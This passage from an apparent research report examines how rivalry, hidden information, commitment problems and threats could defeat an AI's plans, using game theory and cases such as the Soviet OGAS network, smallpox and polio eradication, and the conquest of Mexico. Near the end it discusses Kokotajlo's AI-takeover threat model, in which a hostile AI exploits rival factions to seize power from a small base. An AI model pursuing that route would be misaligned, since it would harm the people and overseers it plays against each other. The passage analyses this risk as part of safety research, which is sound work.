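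The theorem also stops applying if the AI can learn enough about the figures, even if not their exact values. If the company's accounts show that it would certainly accept $450 million, and budget papers show that the ministry would certainly pay $500 million, both would accept a final offer of $475 million. A superhumanly capable AI should be good at such inferences. However, the company has a reason to withhold its accounts from a mediator that might pass them on. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes this as a commitment problem, because the people sharing information can't credibly promise not to exploit what they learn.

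Sometimes one person's information is a clue to another's. The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that an organiser can use such correlations to give people a reason to report honestly. Suppose two neighbouring regions each know whether their own outbreak is mild or severe, and each wants to exaggerate to get more doses. If one outbreak is severe, the other is severe 80% of the time, and if one is mild, the other is severe 20% of the time. The AI allocating the doses attaches a bet to every report of a severe outbreak. The region wins $1 million if its neighbour also reports a severe outbreak, and pays $4 million if the neighbour reports a mild one.

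If the neighbour is honest, a region with a severe outbreak breaks even on average, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A region that lies about a mild outbreak loses $3 million on average, because 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. The AI can raise the stakes until lying costs more than the extra doses are worth. Crémer and McLean's result was about auctions, but later economists extended the idea to bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

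The scheme works only if the regions can afford to lose their bets and the AI knows the correlation. It also fails if the regions collude, since they can both report severe outbreaks and collect $1 million each. More intelligence would help the AI work out the correlation but wouldn't help a poor region pay. An AI that could test the sewage itself would have less need for the bets.

Other economists have found further exceptions. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to someone regardless of their wealth or whether they own the item. Without it, a buyer and a seller can sometimes secure the full gain from trade. Garratt and Pycia later argued that this holds for realistic levels of risk aversion, even when each side hides a lot. They also cite earlier work showing that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of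 buyers and sellers grows. An AI that designed five different cures, each needing a different company's patent, would therefore weaken every company's bargaining position.

### Strategic voting

Some decisions can't be settled by a price, so people vote on them. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under almost every voting rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The theorem applies when voters may rank three or more options in any order, each option can win, and the rule picks one winner without using chance. Under these conditions, the only rule that never rewards a dishonest vote is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

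Suppose nine regions vote on whether a new vaccine should go first to hospitals, schools or ports, and the option with the most votes wins.

| Number of regions | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hospitals | Schools | Ports |
| 3 | Schools | Hospitals | Ports |
| 2 | Ports | Schools | Hospitals |

If everyone votes honestly, hospitals win with four votes. But the two regions that want ports prefer schools to hospitals, so they can vote for schools, which then win by five votes to four. An AI could design a rule that prevented this trick, but every non-dictatorial rule would still reward dishonest voting under some set of preferences. Giving every region its own superhumanly capable adviser could make matters worse, because the advisers would be better at finding these tricks.

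The theorem doesn't show how often people will vote dishonestly or how much harm that will do. In this example, five of the nine regions prefer schools to hospitals, so the dishonest votes arguably improved the result. The problem disappears in some common cases. With only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. If regions are choosing how much to spend, and each wants an amount close to its own ideal, the AI can choose the median of the reported ideals. A region that wants to spend more than the median can't raise it by exaggerating.

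An AI could also infer what people want from their behaviour instead of holding a vote. People might then change their behaviour to influence the AI, as they have done with real algorithms (see "Experiments with AI among people whose interests conflict").

### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war. Because war harms both sides, two states should both prefer to settle beforehand on terms that reflect the likely result. Fearon asks what prevents them from reaching such a settlement.

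In his model, states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and war costs the two states cA and cB. Suppose p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. The width of this bargaining range, 0.2, equals the two states' combined cost of war.

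This result assumes that the territory can be divided, that neither state seeks risk for its own sake, and that each state acts like a single person who suffers the harm war causes. A leader who expects a war to keep him in office may not suffer that harm. If B's leader gained 0.2 from fighting instead of losing 0.1, A would need at least 0.5 of the territory to prefer peace, but B's leader would concede no more than 0.4. An AI might do better by offering him a safe retirement than by proposing a different border.

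Fearon discusses three reasons why even rational states might fight: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

Private information can make both sides too confident. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance. If each expects losses from fighting worth 10% of the territory, A wants at least 70% of the territory and B wants at least 50%, which together is more than the whole. They could correct this by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders expected to defeat Japan easily, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't just announce how good its army was, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining its plans might also have ruined them.

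States can also fight when they agree about who would win, if one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose there is a 60% chance that war would do 0.3 of harm to B and a 40% chance that it would do only 0.1. A could safely demand 0.7. If it demands 0.9, B will give in if the harm would be high and fight if it would be low. War is worth 0.5 to A, so the bolder demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average. That is more than 0.7, so A accepts a 40% risk of war. B can't prevent this by saying that war would do it little harm, because it would say the same if the harm would be high. To be believed, it has to make a sacrifice, such as mobilising troops, which may bring war closer.

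Indivisible stakes are the least convincing of the three reasons. States can usually trade one issue for another or pay compensation, and Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that if A and B can't divide a holy city, they could hold a lottery that gives it to A with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for both than war. The obstacle is that the loser may refuse to hand over the city, so Powell treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem.

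### When a shift in power makes attack rational

Two states that know everything about each other can still fight if one is becoming stronger. The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise.

Suppose the two states divide something worth 1 every year, and each year counts for δ (delta) times as much as the year before. If δ is 0.9, the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. A war would give the winner everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ this year and p₂ from next year, and war would cost the declining state c. If the declining state attacks now, it expects

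(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most everything this year. From next year, the rising state will leave it only as much as it could expect from fighting then. So waiting is worth at most

1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

The first amount is larger, and attack is therefore rational, when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

For example, let c be 1, and let the rising state's chance of winning increase from 40% to 60%. The declining state would get 5 from attacking now and at most 3.7 from waiting. A deal that gave it 60% of the benefits every year would be worth 6 to it and 4 to the rising state, which would get only 3 from an immediate war if fighting also reduced its payoff by 1. Both states would do better under the deal than in an immediate war, so they would sign it if someone could enforce it.

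With these figures, an increase from 40% to 46% would be enough to make attack rational. Under Powell's more general condition, fighting follows if the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In one version, the declining state makes the offers and the future matters almost as much as the present. If fighting destroyed 20% of the value in that version, the rising state's chance of winning would have to increase by more than 25 percentage points for fighting to follow. A smaller shift is enough in Fearon's model because the rising state makes the offers and keeps all the savings from peace.

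A well-meant AI plan could cause such a shift. If an AI doubled the incomes of two hostile countries, but one grew rich ten years before the other, the slower one might attack in the meantime. The AI could reduce the danger by spreading the benefits more evenly. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they compensated rivals for territorial gains.

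The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. In the earlier example of a territory worth 1, where war costs each side 0.1, A might win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. To give up the chance of a surprise attack, A would need a share of at least 0.65 and B at least 0.45. These shares add up to 1.1, so any split leaves at least one side with a reason to attack. This happens whenever the difference between the two probabilities is larger than the total cost of war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large, but smaller ones still narrow the range of safe deals. An AI planning disarmament would have to keep this advantage small at every step, including the late steps, when a few hidden missiles would matter most.

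### What an AI mediator or enforcer could change

An AI mediator could help most when leaders honestly disagree about who is stronger. Fearon thinks that leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated war may cause more of this disagreement than secret information does. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because an opponent refused to back down in a crisis. If he is right, a trusted AI that forecast wars much better than any general could prevent some of them without learning any secret information.

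Secrets are harder to deal with, because even a recommended settlement can reveal them. An AI could inspect both armies and tell the two states only how it recommends dividing the territory. But if state A expected 60% and the AI recommended 45%, A would learn that it was weaker than it had thought, and state B might ask for more. A state that was bluffing would therefore have a reason to refuse the inspection, although refusing might expose the bluff.

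An AI that tries to help one side can harm it by being well informed. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games where this happens unless the AI can commit in advance to revealing nothing. Suppose an AI publicly confirms that its country's defences are strong whenever they are. An enemy will then take silence as a sign of weakness and attack. The country might have been safer if the AI had never reported on its defences, but once the AI sees that they are strong, it has a reason to say so.

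More information doesn't always bring peace either. Powell argues that Britain grew readier to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. If an AI had revealed Hitler's aims in 1936, the war might have started earlier, though perhaps on better terms for Britain. Powell also describes states that fight because peace is too expensive. If two states had to spend 25% of their resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would destroy 20% but end the need for deterrence, they might prefer the war. A mediator could help such states by finding a cheaper way for both to stay safe.

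An AI enforcer could remove commitment problems by punishing whichever state broke the deal. It would need power over both states, either as their ruler or as a delegate that neither could dismiss alone. Each government would have to trust that the other hadn't secretly built the AI to favour its own side. Creating the enforcer would also shift power. A state that expected to lose from the shift might attack the AI's data centre while it still could, for the same reason that a declining state attacks a rising one. The section "Competition among AI developers and governments" covers a related model of states racing to build AI.

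An AI that understood all of these causes might still be unable to predict every war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a given crisis is partly a matter of chance. If everyone could foresee that a demand would lead to war, the states would change it. An AI could make war less likely, but if its intended outcome required peace in every crisis for a century, bad luck could still prevent it.

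### Trade between groups with different values

Disputes could continue after superhumanly capable AI had made everyone rich. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether people with different values could still reach a very good future by bargaining. They are optimistic about moral trade, in which people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. In one example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering.

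Some of these trades could be enormous. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar society, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take our galaxy and the minority could take the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to make such deals easier. AI delegates could spend a lot of time looking for them at little cost, and superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) offers a small early sign of this, reporting that AI mediators suggested trade-offs more often than human ones.

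Unbreakable contracts would solve the commitment problem in the earlier examples, since a rising state could bind itself to a 40% share. But they wouldn't create gains from trade where none existed. If two groups both want as many resources as possible, and each considers the other's use of them worthless, neither has much to offer the other. Agreeing on what matters may not help. For example, two groups that both value worship but have different gods may find less to trade with each other than either would with a group that mainly cares about nature.

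Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what would happen if most people pursued their own interests. They accept that self-interest has made humanity much richer, because people can often gain by working together, and they expect people with advanced AI to get far more of what they want. But they doubt that self-interest would lead to anything close to the best possible future. For example, people might not create additional happy lives if they gained nothing from doing so, and they might create digital servants with bad lives.

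Greater wealth might not make people much more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit. A person could want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or want to own more than a rival does. If two people each want to own more than the other, an AI can't satisfy both, however much it produces.

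On this view, self-interest would obstruct some intended outcomes much more than others. An AI could end hunger even among selfish people, since food for everyone would take a tiny share of their wealth, but it could fail to achieve the best possible future even if everyone lived in luxury.

### Threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main worry about bargaining is that people could use threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob pays her. If Bob refuses, the animals suffer, and if he pays, Alice spends the money on things he considers worthless. Either way, the outcome is worse by Bob's values than if Alice didn't exist.

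A few carried-out threats could cancel a great deal of good. Suppose people spend 95% of the world's resources on good things and 5% on carrying out threats. If resources spent on harm do 20 times as much bad as they could have done good, the total is 95 − 5 × 20 = −5, and the world is worse than an empty one. These figures are invented, and people disagree about how much more bad things should count than good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future could still be mostly great despite some threats if bad things don't count much more than good ones and there is a limit to how good a future can be. If bad things do count much more, they think a mostly great future is unlikely unless people can prevent the threats.

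Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the subject closely, and that researchers publish little about it because spreading the ideas might encourage threats.

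There is reason to be less pessimistic, because carrying out a threat usually leaves the person who made it worse off, as fighting a war does, so both sides would gain by settling beforehand. If they understood each other perfectly, Bob would know exactly when Alice was serious, and she would rarely have to harm any animals, though the extortion would not decrease.

A victim can also make threats unprofitable by refusing to pay often enough. Suppose Alice demands $10 million from Bob, and carrying out her threat would cost her $5 million. If Bob pays with probability q, she expects to gain 10q − 5(1 − q) million dollars, which is positive only if q is more than one-third. If Bob has a firm reputation for paying less often than that, Alice has no financial reason to threaten him.

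However, the contracts that make moral trade possible could also help Alice. She could bind herself to carry out the threat whatever Bob does, before she learns that he has bound himself never to pay. The threat would then go ahead even though both of them would lose. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each side gains by committing first. In 2018, the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed a possible remedy called a "surrogate goal". An AI would be designed to care as much about preventing something harmless, such as the destruction of a particular worthless object, as it cares about people's lives. Someone who wanted to extort it could then threaten the object instead, and nobody would die if the AI refused to pay. This works only if the person making the threat has no reason to prefer hurting people and believes that the AI really cares about the object.

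An AI that cares about people may be easier to threaten than one that doesn't. If a general vows to bomb a city unless the AI abandons its disarmament plan, an AI that cares about the inhabitants has a reason to give in. If the AI cared only about removing missiles, the general would have to threaten its computers or the plan itself. A more capable benevolent AI might be able to find the bombs or protect the city, but if it could do neither, it would have to abandon its plan or risk the lives of people the plan was meant to help.

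## Historical cases in which rivalry defeated a workable plan, or helped a stronger party

History offers some evidence of how people wreck sensible plans, whereas a model can show only that such plans might fail. Soviet ministries obstructed a computer network that might have helped the whole economy, eradication campaigns eliminated smallpox but not polio, and a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire with the help of its neighbours.

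### A computer network for the Soviet economy

In the early 1960s, Soviet officials planned factory output largely on paper. In 1962, Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, estimated that the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980 if this continued. He proposed OGAS, the All-State Automated System, which would link a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices over existing telephone lines. He also wanted electronic payments to replace cash. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still have made its decisions by plan rather than by market price, but computer models would have sped them up.

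An earlier proposal had failed because it needed the army's help. Anatoly Kitov, an engineer and colonel, suggested that military computer centres could work on economic problems in peacetime, when they had capacity to spare. The historian Slava Gerovitch reports in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the armed forces didn't want to mix military and civilian work. Yee (2017), in a review of Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, adds that Kitov fell out of favour for going over his superiors' heads.

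Glushkov was better at politics. He built alliances with leading economists, and Aleksei Kosygin, who became head of the Soviet government in 1964, took a personal interest in the design. But Glushkov recalls in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, dictated in hospital shortly before he died in 1982, that he worked on the design from 1962 to 1964, sent it to the government, and got no answer.

The main dispute was over who would control the network. The plan put it under the Central Statistical Administration, which collected economic data. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, saw this as a threat to his own ministry. He used his veto, and in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Peters repeats a rumour that Garbuzov also privately warned Kosygin that the Finance Ministry would undermine the reform if the statisticians kept control.

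The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, considered the plan on 1 October 1970. New East Digital Archive notes that Glushkov had been counting on the promised backing of Kosygin and Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader. Both men missed the meeting. Garbuzov argued for more modest uses of computers, such as controlling lights and music in henhouses to make the hens lay more eggs. Yee quotes Peters's book as saying that the Politburo left the project "neither fully rejected nor approved". Glushkov had wanted at least 100 billion roubles and expected savings of about five times the investment over the first 15 years, but the Politburo didn't provide the money.

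In 1971, a Communist Party congress endorsed only the expansion of local information systems. Factories and ministries kept buying computers, but mostly to manage their own operations. The national network remained a proposal, and by 1989 it had more or less disappeared.

Glushkov's memoir shows how an organisation can obstruct a plan while appearing to follow it. His institute designed a management system for a radio factory in Kuntsevo, and he obtained orders for nine ministries to base 600 other systems on it. Most of them had already developed their own systems and didn't want to give them up. According to Glushkov, they attached the Kuntsevo name to their projects, but only the Ministry of Machine Building really used the design. It had started later, so it had less to lose. It installed at least 50 systems at large plants and soon caught up with the others.

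### Whether OGAS could have worked

Historians disagree about how much of the failure rivalry explains. Peters thinks it was the main reason. In an excerpt from his introduction, published in e-flux Conversations' *How Not to Network a Nation*, he contrasts OGAS with ARPANET, the American network that preceded the internet. American researchers cooperated with the help of a state subsidy, while Soviet institutions competed with each other for money and control. In *The Soviet Internet*, Peters (2016) rejects the explanation that Soviet technology was too backward, because the Soviet military already had working computer networks.

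Those networks show that Soviet engineers could connect computers, but not that they could connect enough to manage an economy. In January 1970, the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States. *Technological Reflections*, a study of Soviet data communications, points out that a network depends on hardware, software, training and telephone lines throughout a country, which no single ministry can supply. Glushkov admitted that he had never assembled a good enough team to build the distributed databases that OGAS needed.

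Yee doubts Peters's emphasis on Soviet institutions and thinks OGAS failed mainly because it was a huge project tied to reforming the entire economy. ARPANET began with much smaller ambitions, and US researchers already had plenty of computers and communication links to use. An earlier paper by Peters partly supports this view. Its abstract, in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, attributes the failure to bureaucratic infighting but also calls the design "untenably comprehensive".

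OGAS would have needed honest figures even if its hardware had worked perfectly. Soviet factory managers often hid spare capacity, because a factory that greatly exceeded its target could expect a higher one the next year. The network would have sent their false reports to Moscow faster. Peters says in ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that Soviet technocrats also struggled to allow for informal behaviour in their economic models.

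Technical weakness makes it unlikely that OGAS would have delivered what Glushkov promised, at least by 1980. Rivalry helps explain why the government didn't build a smaller civilian network and improve it, as it probably could have done. Soviet scientists did start to connect research institutes in the late 1970s. So the case is good evidence that ministries can stop a useful project, but weaker evidence that they stopped one that would have saved the Soviet economy.

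A superhumanly capable AI in Glushkov's place could have fixed many of the technical problems. It might also have started with a network so small that no minister felt threatened. Glushkov himself sometimes outwitted his opponents. When the State Planning Committee rejected one of his computer design ideas because the Americans had nothing like it, he persuaded a Swedish company to adopt the idea and sent its brochures to Moscow. The committee then hurried to catch up with Sweden. But the officials who carried out the idea divided it into more than a hundred product classes, which Glushkov thought was far too many.

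The Finance Ministry would have been harder to outwit, because it correctly believed that the network could weaken it. An AI could have offered Garbuzov joint control, but he would have had to trust the statisticians not to push him out once the network was running, which is a commitment problem (see "What game theory shows about hidden interests, broken promises and threats"). *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes Gerovitch's observation that the reformers hoped to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". An AI adviser with a plan to reform the ministries would face the same problem, because the government would decide how it was used.

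### Why smallpox disappeared

In 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. Its member states agreed the following year, but the work went slowly until 1967, when WHO began a more intensive campaign under the American doctor Donald Henderson. Smallpox was then infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine to the campaign, and the United States provided money and staff, especially in West and Central Africa. The last person to catch the disease naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in 1977.

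The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on eradicating smallpox while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. This was easier because neither had much to lose. Both had eliminated smallpox at home but still had to vaccinate their citizens in case travellers brought it back. By one estimate, this cost the United States about $150 million a year in the late 1960s, more than all the international aid the campaign received between 1967 and 1979. Eliminating the disease in countries such as India also gave neither superpower a military advantage over the other. The disarmament plan in this report's running example would be much harder to agree on, because each side's safety would depend on what the other gave up.

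Conflict did slow the smallpox eradication campaign. After the 1971 war in what is now Bangladesh, returning refugees brought smallpox back to the country, which had been free of it. Fighting between Ethiopia and Somalia made the last cases hard to find. Some people also refused the vaccine. In a 1995 article on the campaign's last years in South Asia, the historian Paul Greenough described vaccinators who entered homes by force and held people down. So cooperation with the campaign was not purely voluntary, and an AI that respected people's refusals would have had to find another way to contain some outbreaks.

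Rivalry also continued after smallpox was eradicated. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that the programme produced smallpox virus by the ton. The end of routine vaccination made the virus more useful as a weapon, because fewer people were immune. An AI could therefore eradicate a disease and still leave governments with a reason to keep the pathogen in their laboratories.

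### Why polio persists

The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988, when the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year. Vaccination has since cut cases by more than 99%. India, where crowding and poor sanitation made the virus especially hard to stop, had its last case of wild polio in 2011. Pakistan and Afghanistan are the only countries that have never stopped the wild virus from spreading. They reported 12 cases between them in 2023, 99 in 2024 (74 in Pakistan and 25 in Afghanistan), and about 40 in 2025.

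Part of the difference between polio and smallpox is biological.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of infection | Almost everyone who catches it develops a visible rash | Most people have no symptoms, and about 1 in 200 become paralysed |
| Vaccination | One dose usually protects for years | The oral vaccine takes several doses, and more where sanitation is poor |
| Evidence of vaccination | A scar on the arm | None on the body, so vaccinators mark children's fingers with ink |
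| Outbreaks from the vaccine | The vaccine doesn't contain smallpox virus | The weakened poliovirus in the oral vaccine can occasionally regain its strength and spread |

Smallpox teams could find each patient and vaccinate the people nearby, but polio often spreads unnoticed. If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of causing paralysis, there is about a 61% chance that 100 infections will paralyse nobody (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). Vaccinators therefore have to vaccinate almost every child in a region many times. Polio would have been harder to eradicate than smallpox even if everyone had cooperated.

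Polio's biology also makes each refusal to vaccinate more damaging. In 2003, political and religious leaders in several states of northern Nigeria told parents to avoid the polio vaccine, claiming that it contained HIV or drugs that would make girls infertile. Kano state suspended vaccination for about 11 months. Nigeria's polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 782 in 2004 and more than 1,100 in 2006, and the virus spread from there to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

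Many of the parents were afraid rather than selfish. They had some reason for distrust, because the American company Pfizer had tested an experimental antibiotic on children in Kano during a 1996 meningitis epidemic, and 11 of the children in the trial had died. Politics probably mattered too. The boycott began a few months after a disputed presidential election in which a southern Christian had defeated a northern Muslim, and Kano's new governor belonged to the losing party. Local politicians had an easy way to show their independence by opposing a vaccine that the federal government supported.

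Tests found the vaccine safe, but this didn't end the boycott, because Kano's leaders wanted a test and a supplier they trusted. Diplomats and Muslim leaders from other countries helped arrange this, and the state resumed vaccination in July 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. The arrangement was partly a way for the governor to change his mind without embarrassment. In 2020, WHO certified Africa free of wild polio. The boycott had delayed eradication there by years, during which the virus paralysed children, but had not prevented it.

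### The CIA's sham vaccination drive

The US government wanted polio eradicated, but it helped to undermine the eradication campaign in Pakistan. While searching for Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA paid a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad as a cover for obtaining DNA from people in bin Laden's compound. The press revealed the scheme that July, giving the Taliban a real example to support their long-standing claim that vaccinators were spies.

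*In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, measured the effect. It compared children old enough to have been vaccinated before the news broke with children due for vaccination afterwards. It also compared districts by their support for Islamist parties, because people in districts with more support were likely to be more receptive to the Taliban's message. For each standard deviation of additional support, vaccination rates fell by a further 12% to 20%. The decline affected polio and measles vaccines as well as the hepatitis B vaccine that the CIA had used.

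This design makes it unlikely that a nationwide problem, such as a vaccine shortage, caused the difference. But it can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the Taliban's propaganda about it. And because it measures how much more vaccination fell in some districts than in others, it wouldn't detect a loss of trust that was the same everywhere.

Militants then used vaccination to bargain. In June 2012, a commander in North Waziristan banned polio vaccination there until the United States stopped its drone strikes. This was a threat in the sense used in this report, with local children's health at stake. Other militants murdered vaccinators. Pakistan's polio cases had fallen from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, but they reached 306 in 2014, many in the tribal areas that included North Waziristan. They fell to 8 in 2017, after the army drove the militants out of much of the region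 and health workers could reach the children again. These figures are consistent with the ban having affected the national total more than the CIA's scheme did, though the scheme probably made the ban easier to justify.

As with malaria, a superhumanly capable AI could reduce the need for cooperation by designing a better vaccine, one that gave lifelong protection in a single dose and couldn't revert to a harmful form. A well-informed AI would have warned the CIA that the scheme might cause more deaths than its benefits justified, but the CIA could have ignored the warning. Without soldiers, the AI would still have had no safe way into North Waziristan.

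The AI might also lose people's trust for the same reason the vaccinators did. If one government controlled an AI that ran hospitals abroad, and also used it to find that government's enemies, patients would be right to suspect it. This form of capture could hurt the health programme even if the AI gave every patient excellent care.

### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

Human rivalry can also help a newcomer gain power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec Empire, an alliance of three cities led by Tenochtitlan, collected tribute from millions of people. The Spaniards had steel swords, horses and cannon, which gave them a large advantage in open battle, but they could not defeat the empire alone. In June 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds.

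Cortés survived because the Aztecs had enemies. The most important was Tlaxcala, an independent state that the empire had surrounded and cut off from trade in salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he first arrived, then decided he would be more useful as an ally. After his defeat in 1520, the Aztecs offered Tlaxcala peace if it turned against him, and one Tlaxcalan military leader wanted to accept. The other leaders had little reason to trust the Aztecs to keep their word once the Spaniards were gone. They stayed with Cortés, who offered them a share of the plunder and freedom from tribute.

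Other cities followed. Texcoco, one of the three cities that led the empire, split over who should be its king, and one faction joined the Spaniards. When Tenochtitlan surrendered in August 1521, Cortés had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, who had fought, carried supplies and helped build the boats he used to blockade the city.

Rivalry among the Spaniards could have ended Cortés's expedition. In 1520 the governor of Cuba, who regarded Cortés as a rebel, sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés captured Narváez in a night attack and strengthened his own army by recruiting most of Narváez's men with promises of gold.

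Tlaxcala gained some privileges from the alliance and kept its own local government, but Spain ruled Mexico for the next 300 years. Each ally had a good reason to want the Aztecs gone, and few could have known how many more Spaniards would follow.

### The conquest as a precedent for AI takeover

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses this history in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), along with Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He argues that these men started with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and had rivals on their own side, and that their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not vastly so. He concludes that an AI might also take over from a small base, without first gaining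 anything like a decisive strategic advantage.

If he is right, human rivalry would help a hostile AI succeed. It could offer a weak state help against a strong one, as Cortés did with Tlaxcala. The weak state might accept even if it distrusted the AI, because its familiar enemy seemed more dangerous. To stop the AI, people would have to put their quarrels aside before they were sure it threatened them all.

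The main objection to the comparison is that disease helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with Narváez's expedition, and struck Tenochtitlan that autumn. It killed a large share of the population and the new emperor Cuitláhuac, who had driven the Spaniards out months before. Most of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children. After readers of his article, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, pressed this point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that the lesson may apply only in times of chaos and disruption.

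Smallpox doesn't fully explain these conquests. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, including one of the rulers of Tlaxcala, and Tlaxcala had joined him a year before the epidemic. Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso, succeeded where disease gave Europeans no such advantage. But Afonso captured a chain of ports rather than a large inland empire, so his success is weaker evidence that a small force can take over a whole society.

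A second objection is that Cortés may have been less in charge than he claimed. Ross Hassig's *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* treats the war largely as a conflict between Mexican states, in which Tlaxcala and others used the Spaniards for their own purposes. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) similarly criticises accounts that credit a handful of exceptional Europeans with the conquest. On this view, superior intelligence explains little about the result, because Cortés arrived when many people were ready to fight the Aztecs, and he gave them an opportunity.

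This objection weakens the case that a small lead in cunning is enough to win. It gives less reason to think an AI would be safe, because an AI could also arrive when many people were ready to fight each other. The Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards skillfully, but Mexico still came under Spanish rule.

Unlike Cortés, an AI needs electricity, chips and buildings, which its opponents may control. His soldiers could live off the land, and Spain could send more. But an AI could copy itself and negotiate with every rival faction at once, in their own languages. Cortés had to rely on interpreters such as Malintzin, an enslaved Nahua woman.

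### How far such cases carry over to AI

People remember these cases because they were dramatic, which makes them a poor guide to how common such outcomes are. Many small Spanish forces failed. Francisco Hernández de Córdoba lost about half his men to the Maya in 1517 and died of his wounds. Narváez, after losing to Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four are known to have survived. An estimate of a small invader's chances would have to count these expeditions as well as the famous conquests.

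The same problem affects the evidence that rivalry defeats good plans. Historians write books about OGAS partly because its failure was striking, while many projects overcome early resistance and attract little attention. For instance, chemical companies at first resisted limits on the gases that damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support an international agreement in 1986, as it was developing substitutes it could sell, and governments signed one in 1987. Other plans may have failed so early that they left no record. Three or four selected cases therefore can't establish how likely an AI would be to fail.

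These historical cases help show which conditions matter. Smallpox eradication suggests that enemies can cooperate when success gives neither side an advantage over the other. The Kano boycott suggests that local leaders can delay a programme even when they can't end it. But any two cases differ in several ways. The smallpox and polio campaigns dealt with biologically different diseases, in different decades and around different wars, so nobody can say exactly how much of polio's persistence is due to conflict.

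None of the planners was superhuman, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Glushkov, Henderson and Cortés were very capable, but so were some of their opponents. A superhumanly capable AI might have avoided their mistakes, such as asking the Politburo to approve an enormous system all at once. It would have had more trouble with obstacles that didn't depend on anyone's mistake, such as the fact that Garbuzov stood to lose influence or that the commander in North Waziristan controlled the roads.

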